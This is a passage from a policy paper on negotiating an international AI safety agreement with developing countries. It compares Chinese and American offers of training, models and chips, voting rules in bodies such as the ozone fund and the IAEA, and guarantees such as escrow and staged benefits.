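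India is more cautious about giving UN bodies new powers. In June its ambassador told the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel that their work must stay "firmly anchored in the mandate" that governments had agreed (Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*). India would probably be wary of Stauffacher's proposal to let the same panel revise a limit on training.

### Compute, money and technology

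The New Delhi declaration has the widest support of these texts. By the end of the summit, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. The endorsers include the United States, China and Russia, according to NewsX. The declaration describes digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity as "prerequisites for deploying AI", as quoted in *88 Nations Unite* (2026). Its seven themes, listed by News On AIR (2026), include skills, energy efficiency, trustworthy systems and wider access to AI resources.

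None of this obliges anyone to pay. The declaration's signatories "took note" of a charter on access to basic AI resources, which Business Today (2026) describes as voluntary and non-binding. The lack of obligation is probably why the United States and China could both endorse the declaration.

Some governments have asked for money more directly. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the proposed UN fund for AI capacity. India supports the Secretary-General's ideas for voluntary financing and wants to bring "compute, data, skills, and safety" to every country, according to its Permanent Mission to the UN. India thus lists safety among the benefits countries would receive, whereas most drafts of an AI safety agreement treat it as an obligation.

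Governments at Geneva increasingly agreed that countries need to build capacity as well as gain access, according to the co-chairs' summary outlined in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The field experiments in Kenya and Nigeria also suggest that access alone is not enough.

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, and the South Centre wants governments to make it mandatory. Rich countries have resisted this more firmly than almost any other demand, first over seabed mining and later in the Pandemic Agreement. But in AI, technology transfer could mean anything from sharing the secret weights of a frontier model to providing an open-weight model and an engineer to install it. Negotiators would get further if developing countries asked for open-weight models and help installing them.

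### National data and national models

The South Centre also wants governments to treat AI training data as "a sovereign resource", so that developing countries control how others use it and share in the proceeds. This could help with unreleased material such as hospital records, though not with published text. The policy might also hold back developers in the South. For example, a Nairobi start-up that wanted to train on public broadcasts in Kiswahili might need permission from the governments of Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

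India has taken the clearest position on models. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. India says it hosts nearly 300 open-source models and more than 2,000 datasets. The South Centre likewise wants national rules to be compatible rather than identical, with room for each country to experiment. Even France partly agrees, with President Emmanuel Macron saying that every region should have its own computing power and language models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

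A low ceiling on training compute would conflict with Jaishankar's principle. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would not affect most current national projects, but the principle, taken literally, rules out any limit that an Indian company might one day reach. India might still accept a limit that its own negotiators had helped to set and could renegotiate later.

### Whether to slow frontier AI

Pakistan has come closest to accepting a slowdown. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must control the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace and restricted the others, he said, safety could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". He wanted countries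 to make decisions in UN forums open to all of them.

A high ceiling could meet most of Dar's conditions because it would bind American and Chinese companies first. Current chip controls do not meet those conditions, since they restrict the countries that are behind but not the leader.

Nigeria was less receptive. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and pointed to what AI could do for health, farming and schools. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued at a conference in Shanghai that countries need to take part in the AI economy before they regulate it (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Expectations of AI's benefits vary widely. The World Bank has said that AI could bring a century of development in a decade if countries fix their electricity, connectivity and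 skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates a gain of about 4 per cent over ten years for sub-Saharan Africa.

Shettima also acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. He objected to an agenda built around risk, but in the quoted passages he doesn't rule out reporting incidents or testing systems. Nigeria might well accept those duties in an agreement mainly about development.

Argentina would be harder to win over. President Javier Milei objects to government control of AI in principle and promised not to regulate it in advance. He also offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that use AI agents. This is the race to the bottom that Trager and colleagues feared. A side payment might not change his mind, because his objection is not mainly about cost.

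These disagreements may explain why the Geneva summary is cautious. It reports convergence on AI's promise, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation, but not on limiting the most capable systems.

### The African Union and BRICS

Regional groups have mostly avoided the question of limits. The African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, is mainly about using AI for development. It includes investment in skills, data and computing, as well as national rules to manage harm. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali endorsed a plan for a $60 billion AI fund, to be raised from public, private and charitable sources. That is 20 times the target for the UN's proposed fund, but endorsing the plan did not secure the money.

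BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI in July 2025. Its leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, capacity-building for developing countries, respect for each state's laws, and open-source cooperation.

Magliveras mentions a suggestion that the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's new international body, is an offshoot of BRICS. Its membership only partly fits this, since by August 2026 seven BRICS members had signed its founding agreement but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not. Southern campaigners want more than either group has asked for. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, calls for differentiated responsibilities, as in the climate treaties, and for publicly owned computing on a global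 scale.

### What China offers

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records eight more signatures by the end of July. In November, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38.

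SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 signatories, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Viet Nam. Eleven were then among the least developed countries, none of which signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. The members have about 40 per cent of the world's people, and China alone accounts for over two-fifths of that share. A Chinese estimate of nearly half looks too high.

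The agreement places few demands on its members. As Magliveras explains, any state may apply, and the text sets no criteria for entry. Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the UN's postal agency, the Universal Postal Union, with a special class for the poorest countries. They must give at least a year's notice to leave. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. One of its stated purposes is to address AI risks together, but its listed functions do not include testing models, receiving incident reports or inspecting data centres.

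The benefits are equally loosely defined. WAICO is supposed to match members that need something with members that can supply it, promote training and open-source software, and coordinate national rules and technical standards. None of this entitles a member such as Ethiopia to a particular number of chips or training places. When Ethiopia signed, its technology ministry spoke of its commitment to AI and international cooperation, but the passages quoted in Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) name no specific benefit.

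WAICO also had not started work by early November. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China's legislature approved the first on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

The standards work could bind members more than the treaty does. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standard-setting, notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. If a ministry's staff had trained on Chinese systems and its rules matched those systems, changing suppliers would be expensive.

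Training is the second part of China's offer. A Chinese official quoted by China Daily said that China runs regular exchanges and courses to help developing countries with technology, talent and regulation. Xinhua and China Daily are state media, so their reports show how Beijing wants others to see these programmes but are not evidence that the courses work. But TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that one Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in South-East Asia through such programmes.

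The open-weight models are worth more, and countries can get them without joining anything. China's government presents them as a public good that can reduce inequality between countries. But the best ones need a lot of hardware. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). At one byte per parameter, it would need the memory of five servers with eight H100s each, or 40 chips costing about $1.25 million. Compressed to half that size, it would still need three servers, or 24 chips. A country that ran the model on its own machines, as China encourages, would therefore need more than 16 chips, the limit above which Scher and colleagues want registration and inspections.

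### What the United States offers

The United States mostly offers hardware, which China cannot match. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent (reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an AI export programme. Groups of American companies can propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can support the chosen packages with loans and guarantees. The companies must include cybersecurity measures and follow American export rules. The buyer pays and accepts those rules, but does not have to report incidents or test for dangerous capabilities.

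Pax Silica, a group launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. Its declaration is not binding. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama joined at a summit in June 2026, along with the EU and three of its members, bringing the number of signatories to 24. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined earlier in the year. None of the June entrants is African. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

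The group has some money, though little of it is for capacity-building. The State Department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money would pay for a digital system that verifies where shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. This could help exporters and ports, but it would not provide computers to universities that lack them.

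Chip export controls are the coercive side of the American offer. Washington can grant a licence as a reward, refuse one as a penalty, and reverse either decision later. In July it relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after the country supported it in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Other buyers will have noticed that the reward was for military and diplomatic help.

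Buyers also have reason to worry about losing access. Kerry argued separately in July that the Trump administration had badly damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI by embargoing Anthropic's latest models.

| Offer | What it gives | What it asks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Training, partners for projects, a seat | Annual dues and a year's notice to leave | Guaranteed sums, chips, safety duties |
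| Chinese open-weight models | Free downloads | Respect for the licence | Hardware, support, control of misuse |
| American AI export programme | Packages of chips and software, with public finance | Payment and obedience to export rules | Secure long-term supply, safety duties |
| Pax Silica | A place in supply chains, some project money | Support for a non-binding declaration | Help for the poorest countries, safety duties |
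| Chip export controls | Licences for favoured buyers | Limits on resale and use | A say for buyers, any general link to AI safety |

### How a rival offer raises the price

If a country would lose a rival's offer by joining an AI safety agreement, that offer improves its outside option and can increase what it must be offered to join. The earlier worked example assumed such a loss. But WAICO and Pax Silica are not mutually exclusive. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. If Kenya can keep its Chinese training courses after joining a safety agreement, the courses are no reason to stay out.

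China's offers can still make the agreement less attractive, because a second set of training courses is worth less than the first. The agreement's sponsors would then have to offer something China does not, such as a dependable supply of advanced chips, the benefit frontier AI states are least willing to give.

Southern governments would need even more compensation to join if membership meant giving up what the rival supplies, as it could under the proposed bans on new open-weight releases and on AI from uncertified countries. If China stayed outside such an agreement, Southern members would lose access to new Chinese models. Compensation would have to cover the servers they had bought and the software they had built, as well as the cost of inspections.

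Bilateral chip deals probably do the most damage to the prospects of an agreement. A Gulf monarchy that can buy advanced chips in return for military support gains little from a treaty that offers the same chips in return for inspections. Outside the frontier AI states, the countries in this position also have the largest data centres, and an agreement most needs their cooperation. Malawi has no comparable deal to give up and had not signed WAICO's agreement by August, so rival offers should hardly change what it would want in return for joining.

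For now, this effect is mostly a prediction. WAICO has no record of delivering anything, and Pax Silica's funding is modest. Governments in negotiations also have reason to exaggerate what a rival has promised them. Sponsors of an agreement should therefore ask what a country has actually received before raising their own offer.

### When rivals might ask for the same duties

If China and the United States both attached the same minimum duties to what they supply, a country could still choose between them but could no longer avoid the duties by switching. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with civil nuclear exports while competing for the same customers.

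Rivals are most likely to do this when a duty protects both of them and places little burden on the recipient. Suppose an American package worth $20 million required the buyer to keep an incident-reporting office, at the $200,000 a year used in the earlier example. Few governments would turn to China to save that amount. But Indonesia or India might well change supplier to avoid a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A sponsor that asked for the ban when its rival did not would lose customers, so neither has much reason to go first.

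Speakers at the Security Council in September proposed several measures that could form a common minimum. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific panel's co-chair, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wanted fast and accurate incident reports. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

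The weapons ban would be the easiest to agree on and would change the least by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any means, and both the United States and China belong to it. A duty to report incidents would add more. The two countries have accepted the idea between themselves, but they have not yet publicly defined what they must report through their channel.

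Existing programmes could take on some of these duties without a new institution. Contracts under the American export programme could require buyers to report serious incidents, and WAICO could ask the same of members that take part in its projects. If Pax Silica's shipping system works, it might also supply much of the data for a chip register. Incident reports should go to a shared centre, since few governments would want to send evidence of their failures only to Washington or Beijing.

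American policy is the larger obstacle at present. In a speech quoted by Global Times, Trump told the General Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He has also called fears about the technology a "hoax". His June 2026 order on frontier models only lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. American officials would find it awkward to demand more from a Kenyan ministry than from an American company. Putting such demands in an export contract would at least not require a global regulator.

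In May, China's foreign ministry said China and the United States "should work together" on AI governance, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. But WAICO's appeal rests partly on respect for national sovereignty, so new duties might make it less popular. China also could not enforce a reporting duty on an open-weight model once people have copied it, only on things it continues to supply, such as hosted services, equipment and training.

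The recipients could also make the request themselves. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan have signed both WAICO's agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call, which asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. If they proposed the same duty inside WAICO, China would find it harder to dismiss the idea as a Western attempt to hold developing countries back. Kazakhstan could also propose it in Pax Silica.

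## Voting rights and guarantees that promises will be kept

In most of the bargains proposed for AI, the two sides would act at different times. A developing country might cancel a training project this year in return for chips or model access over the next ten. Once its engineers had found other jobs, it could no longer build its own model, and the frontier AI states would have less reason to keep supplying it. Those states, in turn, could spend years paying for an inspection office that carries out no inspections. This is a commitment problem, because both sides would gain from the exchange but neither can be sure that the other will still want to keep its promise later.

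The United States and North Korea both broke promises they made in a 1994 deal. North Korea froze its plutonium production, and the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors by about 2003. The oil often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed.

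### Who can block a decision

Under consensus, every member has a veto. The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, made decisions by consensus until 2019. Its board has 12 members from developing countries and 12 from developed ones. In 2018, the American member blocked a Chinese project although the United States had gone back on $2 billion of its pledge, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. In 2017, Britain refused to back grants for Argentina and Paraguay.

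The board now votes when consensus fails. The table compares its rule with four others, assuming that every member votes.

| Body | Who votes | What a decision needs | Fewest members that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Climate Fund board | 12 developing and 12 developed countries' members | Four-fifths, with fewer than four opponents in each group | Four from one group, or any five |
| Ozone fund committee | 7 developing and 7 developed countries | Two-thirds, with a majority of each group | Four from one group, or any five |
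| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board | 35 countries | A majority, or two-thirds for the budget | 18, or 12 on the budget |
| International Seabed Authority council | 36 countries, in four chambers | Two-thirds, with no chamber's majority opposed | Three |
| World Bank's main lending arm | 189 countries, mostly by capital held | Half the votes for a loan, 85 per cent to amend the charter | One (the United States), on amendments |

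Although the first two rules look almost identical, four members are a majority of one side in the ozone committee and only a third at the Green Climate Fund. Small regional groups had wanted that extra protection. According to the Green Climate Fund's minutes, one board member thought that even a group with three seats should be able to stop a policy. *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019) describes the four-fifths rule as the most contentious part of the talks, which ended at three in the morning.

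The ozone rule replaced one that favoured rich countries. Under the 1987 text, members could tighten the limits on CFCs by a two-thirds vote, but only if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of total consumption. Rich countries used most CFCs, so no tightening could pass without their support. The London text published by the Ozone Secretariat dropped the consumption test and required majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The fund's committee uses the same double majority, and its chair alternates each year between the two groups, under UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*. The fund also needs a government's agreement before spending money in its country.

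At the IAEA, the outgoing board chooses 13 members of the next board, mainly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22. No country has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. A low threshold suits this kind of decision because a high one could let a suspected country and a few allies block any finding against it.

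The seabed council gives the most protection to small groups with a lot at stake. The main consumers of the minerals, the main investors in seabed mining and the main exporters from mines on land each have a chamber of four members, and the developing countries in the other 24 seats form a fourth chamber. A majority of any chamber can block a decision, so three investors can stop something that the other 33 members want. However, a mining application recommended by the authority's experts goes ahead unless two-thirds of the council, including a majority of every chamber, votes against it.

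World Bank votes depend mainly on money. Each member has one vote per share, plus an equal portion of the "basic votes", which make up 5.55 per cent of all votes, according to the World Bank's *Allocation of Votes by Organization*. Basic votes give each of the 189 members about 0.03 per cent of the total. The United States has 15.98 per cent, just enough to block any decision that needs 85 per cent (Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026)).

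These weights are very hard to change. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) says that low-income countries have only 2 per cent of the votes. Bank staff had modelled an increase in basic votes to 8 per cent of the total, which would have raised the share of the 25 low-income countries to only about 2.3 per cent. Even that increase lacked enough support, as did a proposal to choose the Bank's president by double majority.

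### Do votes affect who joins and who gets money?

The effect of votes on membership is hard to isolate because negotiators usually change several terms at once. India and China joined the ozone agreement after the London meeting changed its voting rules, but that meeting also created the fund. Industrial countries joined the seabed treaty after 1994, when they gained their voting chambers and were also freed from compulsory technology transfer.

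The Green Climate Fund provides slightly better evidence. Bose's sources said that developed countries had made the voting rule a condition of paying more into the fund. Twenty-seven countries pledged $9.8 billion that October, but Germany and Norway had already promised to double their contributions.

American behaviour also suggests that large donors value control. The United States has left more than 60 international organisations since 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. These include the Green Climate Fund, which it left in January 2026 and where it had no veto. It has stayed in the World Bank, where it has one. The Trump administration's hostility to climate policy would explain much of this difference on its own. The Bank has also moved closer to American views by ending its targets for climate projects and deciding to phase out its main lending to China.

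The evidence on spending is firmer. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (Kaja and Werker, 2010) found that developing countries with a seat on the Bank's board could expect more than twice as much money from its main lending arm as countries without one, an average of $60 million more. It attributes this more to informal boardroom customs than to votes, so a seat may matter even when it carries few votes. It found no significant effect at the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's arm for the poorest countries. IDA divides much of its money by formula, which probably leaves board members less room to favour their own countries. A small country that seldom gets a seat on an AI fund's board would do well to ask that the fund divide its money by formula too.

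### Which rules would suit an AI agreement

Weighting votes by compute would repeat the mistake of the original 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so it could pass a two-thirds vote alone.

A double majority would work better, but its effect depends on how members draw the groups. If one group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding Britain, Japan, Germany and other likely contributors would remove the vetoes, though the two countries might then refuse to join. A possible compromise would let either country block new duties and budgets but let a simple majority decide whether a member has breached the agreement, as at the IAEA.

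The agreement could adapt the seabed authority's rule for mining applications to update a training limit as algorithms improve. It could set a formula for the updates, and each one would take effect unless a majority in every group rejected it. Developing countries would have a real say over the formula at the start, and no single government could later freeze the limit by withholding its vote.

### Paying before the promise can be broken

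The simplest guarantee is money that a government has already handed over. With escrow, a neutral party holds the money and releases it when an agreed event occurs. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran got access to the money only after Algeria confirmed that 52 American hostages had left Iran. This worked well for a single exchange that everyone could see, but compliance with an AI agreement is ongoing and has no final event that could trigger the release.

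Escrow could still cover the running costs of compliance. Frontier AI states could deposit five years' money with a trustee, which would be $625 million at the earlier invented figure of $125 million a year for 100 countries. The trustee would pay each country's inspection office annually once assessors had confirmed that it was working. If an American president left the agreement in the second year, the offices would have funding for three more. Congress usually approves money for IDA year by year, so a long-term promise from the White House is weaker than one large payment that Congress has already approved.

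Other funds rely on scheduled replenishment, in which donors meet every few years to agree on the next sum. The ozone fund divides the bill among developed countries according to the UN's scale of contributions, so no donor can choose its own share, whereas most other donors can. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $887 million for IDA in 2027, which would be the smallest American contribution in more than 20 years. Donors to the Green Climate Fund want more countries to contribute, and *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes bitter exchanges over this before the board could start planning for 2028 to 2031. A fixed date ensures that governments discuss the money, but the missed climate pledges show that a promised total is unreliable unless donors also agree on their shares.

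The existing UN forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, offers even less. It received no new money from the UN's regular budget, according to Camelli and de Mooij (2026). Their paper, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposes a voluntary trust fund or credits to widen access to AI.

### Benefits in stages, and duties that lapse

Dividing a bargain into small steps limits what either side can lose. Suppose an inspection office costs $1.25 million a year, as in the earlier example. A donor that pays for the full year in advance risks the whole sum if the office does nothing, while one that pays each quarter after a satisfactory check risks at most $312,500. The recipient also risks less, because it can close the office soon after the payments stop.

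The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was also carried out in stages, on a larger scale. The United States and Europe lifted many sanctions in January 2016, on the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed thousands of centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. But in 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. A year later Iran began to exceed them. The deal's inspections gave the United States good evidence of Iran's compliance, but Iran had no similar security against a change in American policy.

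Iran could respond because it had kept much of its equipment and all of its expertise. A country that gives up a national AI project might want the same insurance, perhaps by pausing the training run but keeping the data and holding the team together. This would make the suppliers' promise of chips more credible, since they would know that the project could restart. But it would also give the suppliers less security, and a team that sits idle for three years will probably leave anyway.

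Duties could also lapse if donors stop paying. The ozone agreement goes less far, suspending only non-compliance proceedings against a country that reports inadequate help. An AI agreement could suspend the quarterly chip register or the inspection office on the same terms. It should not suspend a limit on dangerous training, because one donor's failure to pay would then create a haven that endangered everyone. The donor should face a penalty instead. It could lose its vote, as UN members can in the General Assembly when they fall two years behind with their dues.

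All these devices depend on states being worse off if they break their promises. A state whose AI gave it an overwhelming economic and military lead might no longer need its reputation or fear anyone's penalties. Other governments can foresee this, so they have reason to doubt promises about the distant future even if they trust the people making them. No voting rule or escrow account fully solves this problem, so developing countries have a reason to prefer benefits that are hard to take back, such as power lines and trained engineers, and to ask for them early.

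### Access that a supplier can cut off

Remote access to AI models can end abruptly, as many users found in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government thought someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration of this method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

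Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that American officials had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The June order took the new position that it was, and required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos, and *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 30 June.

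The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working. But even close allies had no protection. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had gained access to Mythos only ten days before they lost it. The paper proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, energy and researchers to build frontier models together. India or Brazil might contribute enough to earn a say in such a partnership, but Malawi would probably still be a customer, just of a different supplier.

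Chips inside a country are more dependable. If the supplier stops selling, the chips keep running until they break or become too slow to use, which gives the government a few years to find an alternative. This delay also makes the chips a weaker tool for enforcing an agreement. The remote switch that Scher and colleagues propose would restore the supplier's control but remove most of the owner's security. Members could require an independent panel to approve any shutdown, except in an emergency lasting a few days. They could also leave small clusters without a switch, such as the two servers a hospital would need to run DeepSeek-V3.

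Remote access needs different guarantees. A contract could require notice before any non-urgent suspension and continued access to the previous model whenever the newest one is withdrawn. It could also include a version of software escrow, in which a supplier deposits its code with an agent who releases it to customers if the supplier fails to meet its obligations. For AI, a guarded regional data centre could hold a copy of the model and serve members if the developer cut them off without a finding of breach. The developer would worry about theft, and its government would have to exempt the centre from export controls in advance, because the June order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. Few governments would grant that exemption for their most capable model, though they might for one a generation older.

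### Are conditional benefits coercive?

Many governments in the South object to conditions in principle. In 2019, developing-country members of the Green Climate Fund's board saw donors' calls for better governance as a way of imposing conditions, according to GCF Watch's *Summary Report of the 23rd Board Meeting of the Green Climate Fund*. The Saudi member said the board was accountable to people affected by climate change, not to contributors. The objection is stronger for AI because a country whose hospitals and tax office come to depend on a foreign model may be unable to refuse the supplier's new demands.

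In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way of distinguishing threats from offers. Refusing a threat leaves people worse off than they could otherwise expect, while refusing an offer does not. By this test, extra chips for Malawi in return for an inspection office are an offer, while cutting off a service its hospitals already use is a threat. It is difficult to decide what a country could otherwise expect. If the United States blocks the sale of chips and then makes permission conditional on a treaty, American officials will see an offer, but the buyer will see a threat because it could have bought the chips if they had not been blocked.

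One reply is that conditions are fair if the countries subject to them helped to write them. The double majority gives developing countries this power over the ozone fund's money. But formal equality is not enough. Any government in the Uruguay Round could have refused consent to TRIPS, but American tariffs helped to produce agreement. Members therefore also need to promise not to use outside pressure to get what they failed to win by vote. The joint rules should list the only grounds on which a country can lose its benefits. Iran's member asked the Green Climate Fund for something similar in 2019, arguing that unilateral sanctions should not keep any developing country from the fund's money. Under such a list, the United States could withhold chips for a breach of the AI agreement but not for an unfriendly vote at the UN.

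A second reply is to provide some help unconditionally, which need not weaken the incentive to join. In the earlier example, the country needed a payment of 4, and the two frontier AI states kept a surplus of 2. If they also gave it help worth 1 whether or not it joined, the payment needed would still be 4, and their surplus would fall to 1. Incident warnings and tools for defending computer networks belong in this basic package because they protect the giver too. The package should also include continued service for hospitals, even in a country that has broken the rules. After a hearing, the members would then punish a breach by stopping new chip shipments or early access to models, with a clear way for the country to regain them.

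Conditions also have a practical limit. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied more than 200 reform programmes supported by the World Bank and found in 2000 that domestic politics largely explained which ones succeeded, while the factors under the Bank's control made little difference. A government that wants an AI inspection office may need only the money to run it, but a government that doesn't want one can hire the staff, pass the assessment and then tell the inspectors not to investigate thoroughly.
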